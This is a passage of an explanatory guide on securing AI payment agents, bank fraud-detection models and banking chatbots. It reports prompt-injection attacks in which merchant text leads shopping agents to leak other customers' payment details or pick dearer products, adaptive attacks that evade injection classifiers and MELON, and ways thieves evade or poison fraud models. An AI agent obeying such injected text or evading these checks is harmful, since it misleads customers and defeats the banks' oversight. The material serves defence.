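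Aviv and colleagues ran these demonstrations on their own testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. They do not report the number of attempts or the success rates. The demonstrations show how a badly built deployment can fail, but not how common these faults are. On the same testbed, their automated scanner found 14 of the 18 threats it was meant to find, so a clean scan does not prove that a system is safe.

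Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests in September. They ran Google's unmodified sample agents for version 0.2 on local machines, with a wallet of 51 fictional customers. In each attack, the customer was honest and the merchant wrote misleading product text.

| Attack | What the text makes the agent do | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Fetch another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
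| Branded Whisper | Put a wrong item, price or payee in the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Selection Whisper | Choose the dearer of two suitable products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording of their attacks. In the first round, the attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. The final rates are relevant because a persistent attacker would also revise failed text, but they don't describe a first attempt. The Selection Whisper rate counts recommendations, not signed payments, and was only 23.3% on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

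Selection Whisper is the attack in the example of Ruth's shoes. It uses a false claim rather than an instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in product text does not necessarily help. Its success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across seventeen Google models, and was 41.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude often declined the unfamiliar premium brand or checked availability with the merchant. A model can evidently learn not to rely on a seller's claim, but a shop or wallet usually cannot choose which model the customer's agent uses.

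The researchers also tested false product claims on Google's consumer assistant, the only live product in the three studies. The assistant ignored the strongest claim in all eight trials in which they pasted it into the chat. When it read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials, and in none of the twelve trials using a page without the claim. The test involved no payments. Google has accepted the separate Vault Whisper report as a moderate-severity bug, and a fix was in progress when the paper appeared.

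### Tying the order to what the agent saw

The sample agent in the main tests left the mandates' conditions empty. Google's other sample agent, which makes purchases when the customer is absent, fills in permitted payees and an amount range. Louck and colleagues applied these two conditions to orders from successful attacks on 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 orders that sent money to the wrong seller, and a limit set at the requested price rejected all 534 with an inflated price. Neither condition stopped the 597 orders with an unwanted extra item, because the total had not changed. A developer can therefore block the first two kinds of attack with existing AP2 features.

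For the rest, Louck and colleagues designed a defence called A-VIP. It mostly ignores the merchant's wording and compares the order with other records:

1. The agent gives the wallet a session number instead of a customer's email address. The wallet identifies the customer from the login and returns a token that works once, for one order and one merchant, until it expires. Text that names another customer has no effect, because the request has no place for a name.
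2. When the shop's products arrive, the shopping software saves each one's identifier, price and currency.
3. Before payment, a program compares the order with the saved record. It rejects an item the shop did not display, a changed price or currency, a quantity above the customer's request, or a total that does not add up.
4. The program confirms that the payee is the merchant that displayed the product. It also rejects a reused mandate, an overlong validity period or a second order under one approval.
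5. If the order passes but costs more than the cheapest suitable product, the agent asks the customer to confirm, unless she has set a budget.

The comparisons in steps 3 and 4 caught all seven types of altered order that the researchers tried. The researchers checked the wallet token with a program that goes through every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system, and it found no way to obtain another customer's details. This proof assumes that the wallet and payment processor are honest.

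Louck and colleagues report no false alarms from these checks. This follows partly from the logic of the checks, which have no reason to reject an order that matches the listing. In testing, the checks also accepted all 68 orders in which Selection Whisper had steered the agent but the order still matched the listing. With that sample, the rejection rate for matching orders could still be as high as 5.3%. Real shops may also have discounts, bundles and stock changes that the test did not include.

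The same 68 orders show the limit of comparing records. The customer had been misled in every one, and only step 5 could help. It triggered a confirmation request for all 68 because the promoted product always cost more. Among legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it also interrupted all 16 that gave no budget, and none of the eight that gave one.

The researchers conclude that a budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection, but this can be true only if the promoted product costs more than the budget. Ruth has allowed up to $100, so step 5 as they describe it would allow the $95 shoes without asking her. To catch the $25 difference, the agent would have to ask whenever it passes over a cheaper match, and Ruth might soon approve such requests without reading them. The rule also misses a bad product offered at the lowest price.

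A-VIP adds roughly 20 milliseconds of processing per transaction on a laptop and needs no extra calls to a language model. Coordinating its adoption is harder, because wallets and payment processors both have to change their software, and merchants that have not switched stay exposed to Vault Whisper. Ordinary code must also create the saved record, because a manipulated model could save the wrong price. A-VIP includes a text scanner as a backup, but Branded Whisper instructions rewritten by other models got past it 79% of the time. So far only its designers have tested A-VIP, and not in a live deployment.

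### Payment tokens with built-in limits

A simpler way to restrict an agent is to restrict what it pays with. A network token stands in for a card number, and its issuer can limit where it works. For agents, payment firms can make a token that works only at one merchant, up to a set amount and until a set time. Stripe's shared payment tokens, for example, have all three limits.

If Ruth's agent holds a token that can spend up to $100 at the shoe shop until Friday, the agent cannot use it at another shop or to buy a $400 watch, even if it is hijacked. The payment system enforces these limits, so the protection does not depend on the agent's judgement or on the shop's ability to read a mandate.

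The token doesn't specify the goods, so it could be used to buy $95 sandals instead of running shoes. A checkout mandate can name the permitted items. A mandate can also show that Ruth approved the limits, while a token proves only that somebody set them. The two work well together, and AP2 requires the wallet to restrict its payment credential to the purchase. Even together, they don't stop the shop from steering the agent to the more expensive of two permitted pairs.

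### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If Ruth disputes the purchase, whoever decides the case can gather the AP2 mandates and receipts, check the signatures, recompute the checkout's fingerprint, and confirm that both mandates and their receipts refer to the same order. If everything matches, the records show what the shop offered, what Ruth or her agent approved, and that nobody altered the order afterwards. They do not prove that Ruth was holding her phone, that the agent understood her, or that the product page was accurate.

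Version 0.1 of AP2 comes with a non-binding guide to the evidence in common disputes. If Ruth falsely denies a purchase, her signed mandate is evidence against her. If the agent chooses blue shoes instead of red and she approves them, the cart mandate shows that she accepted the wrong pair. If the agent buys the wrong pair when she is not present, comparing the intent mandate with the order should reveal the mistake.

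The guide has no category for the $95 shoes, because the order satisfies Ruth's mandate. Her best evidence is the false product description, which AP2 does not require anyone to sign or keep. An agent provider that wants to help its customers in disputes should save the pages its agent relied on. AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep mandates or how a bank can obtain them from a shop.

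### Who bears the loss

Payment law was written for people and companies and has no direct rules for software agents. When an agent makes a payment, the legal outcome depends mainly on whether the payment counts as authorised.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person who made the payment had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A customer who appointed an agent and received the shoes would struggle to show that the payment was unauthorised, perhaps even if the agent broke her $100 limit. She can also dispute a billing error, including goods not delivered as agreed, within 60 days of the statement, but this does not help if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

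Regulation E, which covers US debit cards and electronic bank transfers, may be harsher. Under its official commentary, a customer who gives somebody access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, and it is unclear whether an agent's provider would also count. If a thief steals the agent's credentials, the customer has a much better case, because she gave the thief no authority. Her liability is then usually $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and can rise to $500 or more if she delays.

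Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. After a loss or theft, she may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, or more if she was grossly negligent. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that someone used her card or app is not necessarily enough. A valid mandate would strengthen the bank's case but would not be conclusive.

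Under these rules, Ruth has a good claim to a refund if the agent pays $120 despite her $100 limit, provided her bank recognises the mandate as her consent. She has a weak claim against the bank for the $95 shoes, because she allowed the agent to buy them. She can instead complain against the shop for its false description, or against the agent's provider if its contract promises better protection.

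EU and UK customers can also reclaim some card payments that they did authorise. They can do so if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask for a refund. The buyer of the $80 camera might qualify, although the bank would point to the $80 limit on the signed mandate.

Open mandates are also hard to reconcile with strong customer authentication, which for online payments must be linked to a specific amount and payee. Ruth's open mandate may specify neither, so her bank may need to contact her before it pays, or rely on an exemption. If the bank does not require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

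UK credit cards offer another remedy. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the issuer shares liability for a shop's misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This covers the £140 grinder but not the $95 shoes. Even for the grinder, a court might have to decide whether a false statement that only software read had misled Ruth. If her agent pays from her bank account instead, she can use neither section 75 nor a card chargeback. UK banks must reimburse many victims of bank-transfer scams, but that scheme excludes ordinary disputes with sellers, and its rules are written for cases in which the fraudster deceived the customer herself.

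## Protecting fraud-detection models from manipulation

The issuer's fraud model is meant to stop fraud before it happens, while refund rules determine who pays afterward. The model scores every purchase on Ruth's card, whether she, her agent or a thief makes it. A thief who understands the scoring can shape a purchase to keep its score low. A patient thief can also influence what the next version of the model learns.

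### From a payment to a decision

*Features* are the numbers and categories that a fraud model reads. Some, such as the amount, come straight from the payment message. The bank computes the rest from its records, for example Ruth's total spending over the past day. Computed features often make up most of a model's features. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, tested fraud models for bank transfers in 2020. One of its feature sets consists of the amount plus 26 features computed from past transfers.

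The model combines the features into a score. A toy version with invented weights looks like this:

```
score = σ(−4 + 0.004 × amount + 1.5 × new device + 1.2 × foreign)
```

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The amount is in pounds, and the other two features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank refuses any payment that scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose a thief uses Ruth's card number to spend £900 at a foreign shop from his own laptop. The sum in brackets is 2.3, the score is about 0.91, and the bank refuses the payment. If he spends £300 instead, the sum is −0.1 and the score is about 0.48, so the payment goes through.

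In every evasion, the attacker looks for a change he can make that lowers the score below the threshold. Here the change costs him £600, but he can try to recover it by making three purchases of £300. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), a paper on defending such models, uses this kind of splitting as its finance example. The bank can counter splitting by replacing the purchase amount with the card's total spending over the past 24 hours, including the new purchase. The second £300 purchase then brings the total to £600 and the score to 0.75, and the bank refuses it.

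How well a fraud model resists evasion depends heavily on which transaction features it relies on. A card thief can freely choose the amount, time and shop. Changing the device takes more work, such as infecting the cardholder's phone, and the thief cannot erase the card's past spending.

### Following the gradient

With three features, trial and error is enough. An attacker who has a copy of a larger model can calculate which way to move each feature. The best-known method is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which researchers first developed for images:

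```
x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)
```

Here x is the list of features and x′ is the altered list. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that makes the model more wrong.

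In the toy model, the loss for a fraud is −log(score), and its gradient for each feature is (score − 1) times the weight. Since the score is below 1 and all three weights are positive, the method lowers all three features. With ε at 0.5, the amount drops from £900 to £899.50, and "new device" and "foreign" both drop from 1 to 0.5. The score falls to 0.72, but no real payment could have these values, because "new device" must be either 0 or 1. The formula doesn't account for the features' meanings or units.

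*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a widely used public dataset of 284,807 European card purchases from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. It attacked a logistic regression, the same type of model as the toy. Before the attack, the model flagged 92% of frauds (its recall), but only 17% of its flags were frauds (its precision). With ε at 2.2, recall fell to 56%. The researchers then passed the frauds that had evaded this model to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient for the attack to follow. The forest misclassified 94% of them.

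That percentage represents 34 of 36 frauds, and both models were trained on the same data, which a thief would rarely have. The paper's figures for the random forest before the attack also conflict, with one table giving a recall of 95% and another showing no missed frauds. A bigger problem is that 28 of the 30 features are mixtures of the original ones, anonymised to protect customers, and the attack shifted each mixture by 2.2 independently of the others. There is no way to tell whether a real purchase could produce the resulting values. The experiment shows that a simple fraud model can be fragile, but it is weak evidence of what a thief could do to a bank.

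### Learning from approvals and refusals

An attacker usually has no copy of the model and sees only whether each purchase succeeds. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation. It divides the model's features into three groups: those the attacker controls, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as card details; and those the attacker can neither see nor change, such as the customer's past spending.

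The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. For each stolen card, the program reads the known features, chooses values for the ones it controls and submits the purchase. The reward is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The program then shifts towards the values that worked. It needs no training data and no copy of the fraud-detection model.

In a test on simulated card payments, the attacker had no access to the customer's or the payment terminal's history. Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 purchases succeeded, and the average over 4,000 was 97%. Against a random forest, the success rates were 24% over the first 300 and 28% over 4,000. The neural network and the random forest had almost the same recall on ordinary frauds, 81% and 82%, so a bank comparing them on recall alone would have had no reason to prefer either. Because the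 random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, a 28% success rate was a modest gain for the attacker.

On the same 2013 card data that Fok and colleagues used, the random forest did worse. With a quarter of the features fixed and half hidden, the average success rate over 4,000 purchases was 64%, compared with 96% for the neural network. Because anonymisation hides what the features mean, the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker controlled.

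The number of attempts also matters, because the bank in this experiment blocks a card whenever it refuses a purchase. Against the random forest on the simulated data, 4,000 attempts would use up about 2,900 stolen cards. Against the neural network, the first 300 attempts would use up only 60 cards, which a criminal group could obtain. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not an immediate threat to a real system, because it does not handle categories such as the merchant's type of business, limits on how often a card can be used, or delays while a person reviews a payment.

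### Whether a criminal could make the payment

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that read rows of data, as fraud models do. It describes three kinds of constraint on a realistic attack. Some features are outside the attacker's control. Each feature has a permitted range or set of values; for example, the number of new devices must be a whole number. Features also depend on one another, so a card's total spending for the day cannot be less than the purchase just made. Of the 53 studies, 44 considered at least one of these constraints, but only 13 considered all three.

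*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much realistic constraints limit attacks on a fraud-detection model. The researchers attacked a neural network using about 11,800 test payments from IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online card payments. An attack without constraints ruined the model's scores but produced no valid payments, partly because it created cards that were part Visa and part Mastercard. When the researchers repaired such errors at every step, the attack produced an average of 94 valid payments that changed the model's classification. When they also froze the features a real attacker could not change, that number fell to four.

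The data on loan applications gave the opposite result. Discarding invalid applications after the attack left about four successes, which would make the model look safe. An attack that followed the rules throughout and changed only what a borrower controls produced 2,832 successes. Borrowers state their own income and choose the size and term of the loan, and the model relied heavily on such features. A bank can therefore badly underestimate the danger if it tests its model with an image-style attack and discards the impossible results.

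These attacks all start from features, but a criminal has to start from payments, and there may be no sequence of payments that produces the features he wants. Carminati and colleagues started from payments, using about a million real transfers from an Italian banking group plus synthetic frauds. Their attacker has infected the victim's device and seen a month of past transfers, but he fully controls only the amount and time of each new one. He trains a substitute fraud model on old data, tests candidate transfers on it, and submits only those it doesn't flag.

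In one test, an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's fraud-detection model wanted to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts. A random forest passed 63% of the transfers he submitted, but because there were several per victim, it flagged at least one in 93% of the attacks. A logistic regression passed them all. BankSealer, a system then in use at the bank, passed 95% of the transfers and detected 6% of the attacks, though it had also caught only 11.5% of ordinary synthetic frauds. The attacker stole about €650,000 when the bank used the random forest and €2.3 million when it used the logistic regression. These totals include transfers made after the first flag, so a bank that froze the account immediately would lose less.

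Knowing part of the bank's system, such as its list of features, did not help the attacker much, but a perfect copy of the model let him evade every detector every time. This is a strong reason to restrict access to the model's files.

Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella et al., 2021) reports a success rate of 13.6% against a fraud-detection system in production. The attacks left unchanged the fields an attacker could not edit, but assumed the attacker had the training data. The rate is far below most laboratory results but still high enough for attacks to be profitable if each attempt is cheap.

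### Features and rules that resist evasion

The most direct defence is to rely on features that an attacker cannot easily alter. In the FRAUD-RLA tests, the attack succeeded 75% of the time against the random forest when the attacker controlled every feature, and 28% when the attacker could not alter the two histories. The same restriction did not help the neural network, presumably because the features the attacker still controlled were enough to change its decision. Including hard-to-alter features is therefore not enough, and a bank should also check how far the score moves when only the controllable features change. Lunghi and colleagues are studying how to train a model to favour features the attacker cannot control.

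This defence can make the model less accurate, because the features a thief controls are often informative. Without the amount, the toy model would give the same score to otherwise identical purchases of £9 and £900. The defence also works less well for honest customers with little history, because the bank has few reliable features for them. A thief with access to an account can also manipulate its history by making small purchases for weeks, so that a large one looks less unusual.

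Fixed rules used alongside the model can limit how much a thief can steal by evading it. For example, the bank could refuse any foreign purchase from a new device once the day's total passes £500, whatever the model's fraud score. Even if a thief discovers the limit, he cannot get past it by making the purchase look normal.

Badly chosen rules refuse many honest payments. The FRAUD-RLA experiment paired each model with a rule that rejected a purchase if any feature's value was among the 10% most extreme seen in training. With ten independent features, such a rule would refuse about 65% of honest purchases. It was useful in the experiment for discouraging wild guesses, but no bank could run it. A rule should instead target a specific loss the bank wants to limit, and before switching it on, the bank should count the honest payments the rule would have refused last month.

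### Training on simulated attacks

*Adversarial training* means creating altered frauds, labelling them correctly as fraud and including them in the training data. In the original version for neural networks, the model learns from a weighted average of two losses:

```
α·L(x) + (1 − α)·L(x + ε·sign(∇L))
```

The first term measures errors on the original payments and the second measures errors on the altered ones. The weight α sets the balance between them.

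The altered frauds used in adversarial training need to be realistic. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) warns that an unrestricted model of the attacker can create a "perfect adversary" whose data is indistinguishable from honest data. If a bank trains its model on frauds that look exactly like a customer's normal shopping, the model can only learn to refuse that customer's genuine purchases.

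Zeng and colleagues compared defences against attacks that stayed within the constraints. The scores below summarise a model's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of frauds or defaults in the data.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, extreme values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
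| Online card payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Loan applications | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets. The gain was largest for loans, where the attack had pushed the undefended model's score below the roughly 0.20 expected from random guessing. Clipping, which pulls very high or low values back to a limit, did not help the loan model and made both card models worse. This is not very surprising, since extreme values are often signs of fraud.

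Two of the adversarially trained models scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended models did without one. This suggests that the training did little harm to ordinary accuracy, but the test may also have been too easy, because the researchers tested the models with the same kind and strength of attack they had used in training. Adversarial training tends to work much less well against new kinds of attack.

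*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) presents a version designed for banking, again tested on real Italian bank transfers. The bank takes random legitimate transfers and changes the features a thief would control, following simple rules about how thieves behave. It then adds the altered transfers that its current model misses to the training data, labeled as fraud, and retrains the model. This works with any type of model because it doesn't need the model's gradients.

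When the attacker had limited knowledge, the defence usually cut the amount stolen by between 32% and 96%. Even when the attacker knew everything about the system, including the defence, the reduction was between 18% and 84%. One design, which learns from analysts' reviews, improved less and in some tests got worse. Standard adversarial training, tested for comparison, brought no significant improvement.

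Adding artificial frauds also increased the number of honest transfers flagged, by between 13% and 83% depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flags 1,000 transfers a day would instead flag between about 1,130 and 1,830. The bank can limit the increase by adding fewer artificial frauds, and should weigh the money saved against the cost of reviewing the extra flags and the annoyance to customers.

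### Combining different models

A second model might catch a fraud that the first misses, but only if the two models fail on different payments. Thirty-four frauds evaded both of Fok and colleagues' models, which shows that two types of model can share a weakness when they learn from the same data.

Zeng and colleagues tested averaging the outputs of a logistic regression, a neural network and a set of decision trees. Under realistic attack, this combination scored 0.030 on the online card payments and 0.093 on the simulated ones, far below the neural network alone. It ranked first on the 2013 card data, but that test set contained only about ten frauds.

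Giving each model different features may work better than combining different algorithms. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a network intrusion detector with three models: one uses the features an attacker can change directly, another uses the features that depend on those, and the third uses the features the attacker cannot change. A bank could do the same and send a payment to an analyst when the models' scores differ sharply. In Ruth's case, a purchase with a very ordinary amount but a very unusual history would stand out. This approach still needs testing on payments, and running several models costs more and makes refusals harder to explain.

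### What a refusal reveals

Model extraction is harder when each of the bank's answers reveals less. In the toy model, log(score/(1 − score)) equals the sum in the brackets, which has four unknowns: the starting value and three weights. An attacker can solve for all four using the exact scores of four suitable purchases. Real fraud models are far more complicated, but exact scores still make extraction easier, so a bank or payment processor should not send them to merchants it has no reason to trust.

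An approval or refusal reveals much less, but a thief who knew that only the amount mattered could still find the £325 limit for foreign purchases from a new device in about ten attempted purchases, by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits. Basing the score on the 24-hour total disrupts this search, because each approved purchase adds to the total and so affects whether the next one is approved.

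The bank can also count refusals and act when there are too many. It should count them by device, merchant and internet address as well as by card, since the attacker in FRAUD-RLA moves to a new card after each refusal. Card networks see attempts across many issuers, so they can more easily spot a slow search spread over several banks. The limits will catch some honest customers and merchants, such as a customer who keeps mistyping her security code or a shop with a broken terminal.

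Explaining why a payment was refused can help a thief avoid the next refusal. If the shop's screen says "amount too high for a new device", the thief knows what to change. The bank can instead give the merchant one general refusal code and show the cardholder the reason in the banking app after they log in. The cardholder can then fix the problem, while a thief who has only the card number learns almost nothing.

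Another option is to make some decisions random, which increases the number of attempts an evader needs, according to *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. Reversing decisions at random across all payments would cause too many false alarms. In the 2013 card data, 0.17% of purchases were frauds, so refusing a random 1% of honest purchases would create nearly six false alarms for every fraud. Varying the threshold slightly would cause fewer. If the toy bank picks a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for each payment, the thief's limit moves between about £224 and £426, and he learns little from a single approval. The randomness will still cause some wrong decisions on payments near the threshold.

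### Late and false labels

A fraudulent payment that evades the model and goes unreported enters the training data labeled as legitimate, so it can poison later versions of the model. Paladini and colleagues simulated a thief who starts with modest transfers, waits for the bank to retrain the model, and then steals larger amounts as the model comes to accept them. The thief doesn't have to alter the bank's labels, because the bank itself mislabels the transfers.

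When the thief had limited knowledge of the system, he was caught in 55% to 91% of attacks, but some attacks lasted up to two months. The average loss across 30 victims ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the model and the thief's strategy. Real losses should be lower, because the simulation protects a victim only when the model flags a transfer, while many real customers would notice the missing money and complain. Common methods for finding poisoned data do poorly here because they look for unusual records, and the thief designs his transfers to look normal.

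Customer complaints correct the labels, but they arrive late. Suppose a bank retrains its model every two weeks on all payments up to the previous day. If a thief used a customer's card last week and she has not yet read her statement, the new model is trained on the thief's purchase as legitimate. The bank can keep recent payments out of the training data until most complaints have come in, but the model then learns about new kinds of fraud later, which helps the thieves who use them. A reasonable compromise is to use recent payments only when someone has confirmed their label, and to correct for the unusually large share of frauds among confirmed payments.

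Customers sometimes report legitimate payments as fraud, either to get their money back or because they do not recognise the shop's name. Training on these false complaints can lead the model to flag legitimate payments. If the bank labels every chargeback as fraud, it also trains the model to mistake payments disputed over late deliveries or faulty goods for stolen-card fraud. The bank should record why the customer complained and how the case ended, and label a payment as fraud only when the evidence supports it.

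### Payments the bank refused

When a bank refuses a payment, no money moves and nobody can report a fraud, so the bank never learns whether the refusal was right. If it labels every refused payment as fraud, it trains the model to repeat its wrong refusals. If it leaves them all out, the training data lacks the payments the model rated most suspicious, and the next version may fail to flag similar ones.

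The bank can get some of the missing labels by asking customers. If Ruth confirms in her app that she tried to buy the grinder, the bank can label the refused payment as legitimate. But many people never answer, and a thief who controls Ruth's phone can answer for her.

The bank can also approve a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse. Suppose it flags 10,000 payments of about £40 each and approves one in 50. It will eventually learn which of those 200 payments were fraudulent, and it counts each one 50 times in training to represent the refused payments. If 30% are frauds, the experiment costs about £2,400. The bank should exclude large amounts and cards it already knows are stolen, and should bear the losses itself. The sample also gives a fair estimate of how many of the flagged payments were honest.

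### Controlling what enters the next model

A bank can investigate a poisoned label only if it knows where the label came from. It should record every label's source, date, evidence and any later changes. It should also limit who can edit labels and keep a fixed copy of every training set, with a digital fingerprint that reveals tampering. If the grinder shop turns out to be a front, the bank can then find every model trained on its purchases. Contracts with data suppliers should require the same records.

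The bank can make poisoning more expensive by capping how much any one merchant, customer or group of linked accounts contributes to training, so that months of fake purchases at one shop cannot outweigh the rest of the data. Small honest merchants with a few loyal customers may look similar to a fake shop, so the model will learn less about them.

Before a new version goes live, the bank should run it alongside the old one without letting it decide anything. Both versions should also score a fixed set of payments whose labels people have checked by hand, including simulated attacks. Paladini and colleagues' defence depends on a clean starting set of this kind. A weakness that affects few payments may not show in the overall result, so the bank should compare scores by merchant, country and type of payment. It should find the reason for any sudden fall in one shop's scores. Someone outside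 the team that built the model should be able to stop the release.

A bank that compares each version of its model only with the previous one can miss an attacker who manipulates the model gradually. If the score for a certain kind of fraud falls by 0.03 at every retraining, no single drop looks alarming, but after eleven retrainings the score has gone from 0.80 to 0.47 and the payments go through. The bank should also keep a much older version to compare against. Some of the difference will come from drift, the ordinary change in how customers spend, so an analyst has to look at the payments that the two versions score differently.

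## Protecting customer-facing chatbots

When the fraud model refuses a payment, the shop sees only a general code, so Ruth has to look for the reason in her banking app. Suppose she asks the app's chatbot, "Why was my card declined, and can you raise my limit?" The bank only has to read her records to answer the first question, but raising her limit would mean agreeing to lend her more money.

### The path of one question

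Ruth unlocked the app with her fingerprint, so the bank's servers hold a session that links the conversation to her customer number. The chatbot's software should take her identity from that session, because nothing she types can change it. If the software only writes "the customer is Ruth" in the model's instructions, a later message can contradict that. A chatbot on the public website, where nobody has logged in, should have no access to account records. Login doesn't protect Ruth's account if a thief has her unlocked phone.

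An input check then screens the customer's message. It may mask a pasted card number, reject abuse and look for signs of prompt injection. The check can miss an attack or block an honest question, for example when a customer whose card has just failed writes angrily or uses words such as "stolen" and "fraud".

Next, the software gathers material for the model by searching the bank's help pages and policies for relevant passages and retrieving Ruth's recent refusals, balance and limit from the account system. A mistake here can give the model another customer's record, which it may then repeat. Outsiders wrote some of the text, such as the merchant's name on a card payment or the reference on an incoming transfer. From the refusal record, the software should fetch only a reason the bank is willing to give a customer, not the fraud score or the rule that Ruth's payment triggered.

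The model turns all this into an answer, and even without an attacker it can invent one that sounds right. Suppose the fraud model flagged Ruth's £900 purchase, but the chatbot assumes she had reached her credit limit and recommends a higher one. A higher limit would not have got the purchase approved, and it might lead her to borrow more than she can afford.

An output check examines the chatbot's draft reply before the customer sees it. One common method measures how similar the draft is to the documents it was based on, but this can miss a wrong number because "your limit is £2,000" and "your limit is £3,000" are very similar sentences. Ordinary code can do better with numbers by comparing each amount and account number in the draft with the records the software fetched.

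If the chatbot can take actions, the model also writes tool calls, which are structured requests that the bank's software carries out. Ruth asked whether the bank *could* raise her limit, and a model might treat that as an order. Injected text might also cause the model to request a change she never wanted. The safest tool here only opens an application form. Ruth enters the amount and confirms it on a normal screen of the app, and the bank's lending system decides whether to approve it.

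### Why the model confuses instructions with data

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, write the problem in a compact form. The double bar means that one text follows another:

```
prompt            = instruction ‖ data
contaminated data = data ‖ separator ‖ attacker's prompt
```

In Ruth's case, the instruction is to explain the refusal and the data is her account record. The attacker could put their prompt in a payment reference in that record. The separator is any text that makes the model switch from the original task to the attacker's, for example by suggesting that the original task is finished. Attackers can write separators by hand or use a program to search for one that works.

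Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Developers mark which parts come from the bank and train the model to favour them, but training only makes this behaviour more likely, and the software does not enforce it.

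The model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in the data. *AgentDyn*, one of the tests used in *RAISED* (2026), hides attacks in outside content that may also contain instructions the agent has to follow. Similarly, a bank's help page might say that customers must confirm their address before applying for a higher limit, and the bank wants its chatbot to follow that instruction. Whether the chatbot should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the bank allows that person to decide, and the chatbot can't determine either from the wording alone.

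### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a second, usually smaller, model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A bank can add one without changing the chatbot's main model, so it is the easiest defence to install.

Jia and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a free classifier from Meta, on 700 harmless texts and a second set of 200. It flagged 89% of the first set and 84% of the second. It missed no attacks in either set, but this is to be expected from a filter that flags nearly everything. Attention Tracker, which checks whether the model's attention shifts from the original instruction to an injected one, flagged no harmless text but missed 69% of the attacks in the second set.

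Attention Tracker nevertheless had a perfect score on a popular measure, the chance that a random attack ranks as more suspicious than a random harmless text. But a detector that ranks messages well can still perform poorly if its threshold is wrong, and a bank has to choose the threshold before it sees the messages. Attacks, like fraud, are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each attack. If 10 of a day's 100,000 messages are attacks, wrongly flagging 1% of the rest produces about 100 false alarms per attack.

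Those results came from known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and revise their text until it gets through. The team automated this with reinforcement learning and a search that keeps and varies the most promising attempts. It also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three classifiers (PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate text.

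These rates probably overstate the risk to a bank's chatbot. The search received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt, which a bank would never reveal, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. But the human competitors often had little feedback, and in the subset of cases where the researchers compared the two methods, people collectively succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

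A more sophisticated detector, MELON, runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary in the second run. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from injected text. Nasr and colleagues still bypassed MELON in 76% of attempts without using any knowledge of its design. Their success rate rose to 95% when they used that knowledge to write text that made the model behave differently when summarising.

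Nasr and colleagues still see some value in classifiers because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Banks get many of these, so a classifier is worth having if its false alarms are tolerable. But it should not be the only control protecting a customer's account from text written by strangers.

### Training models to ignore injected text

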